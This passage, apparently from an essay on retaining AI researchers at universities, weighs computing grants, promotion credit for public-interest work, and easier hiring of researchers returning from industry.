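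Offering computing power may be a better way to keep researchers at a university than a modest pay rise, since Dragan and Gonzalez both emphasise resources. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $100,000 a year buys 40,000 GPU-hours, which would let a professor plan several years of experiments without applying for computing time for each one. The offer is worth more if it includes engineers.

Sanders and Schneier also want promotion committees to reward work for the public, such as advising governments and maintaining free software. This costs little and suits researchers who stay for reasons other than money, but nobody has shown how many researchers it would keep in academia.

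Universities could also make it easier for researchers to return from industry. Someone who has spent three years at a company may have learned a great deal but published only two papers. A hiring committee that counts papers will prefer a candidate who never left. The committee could instead ask the company's staff for confidential references and invite the returning researcher to teach a trial course on whatever they are free to discuss.
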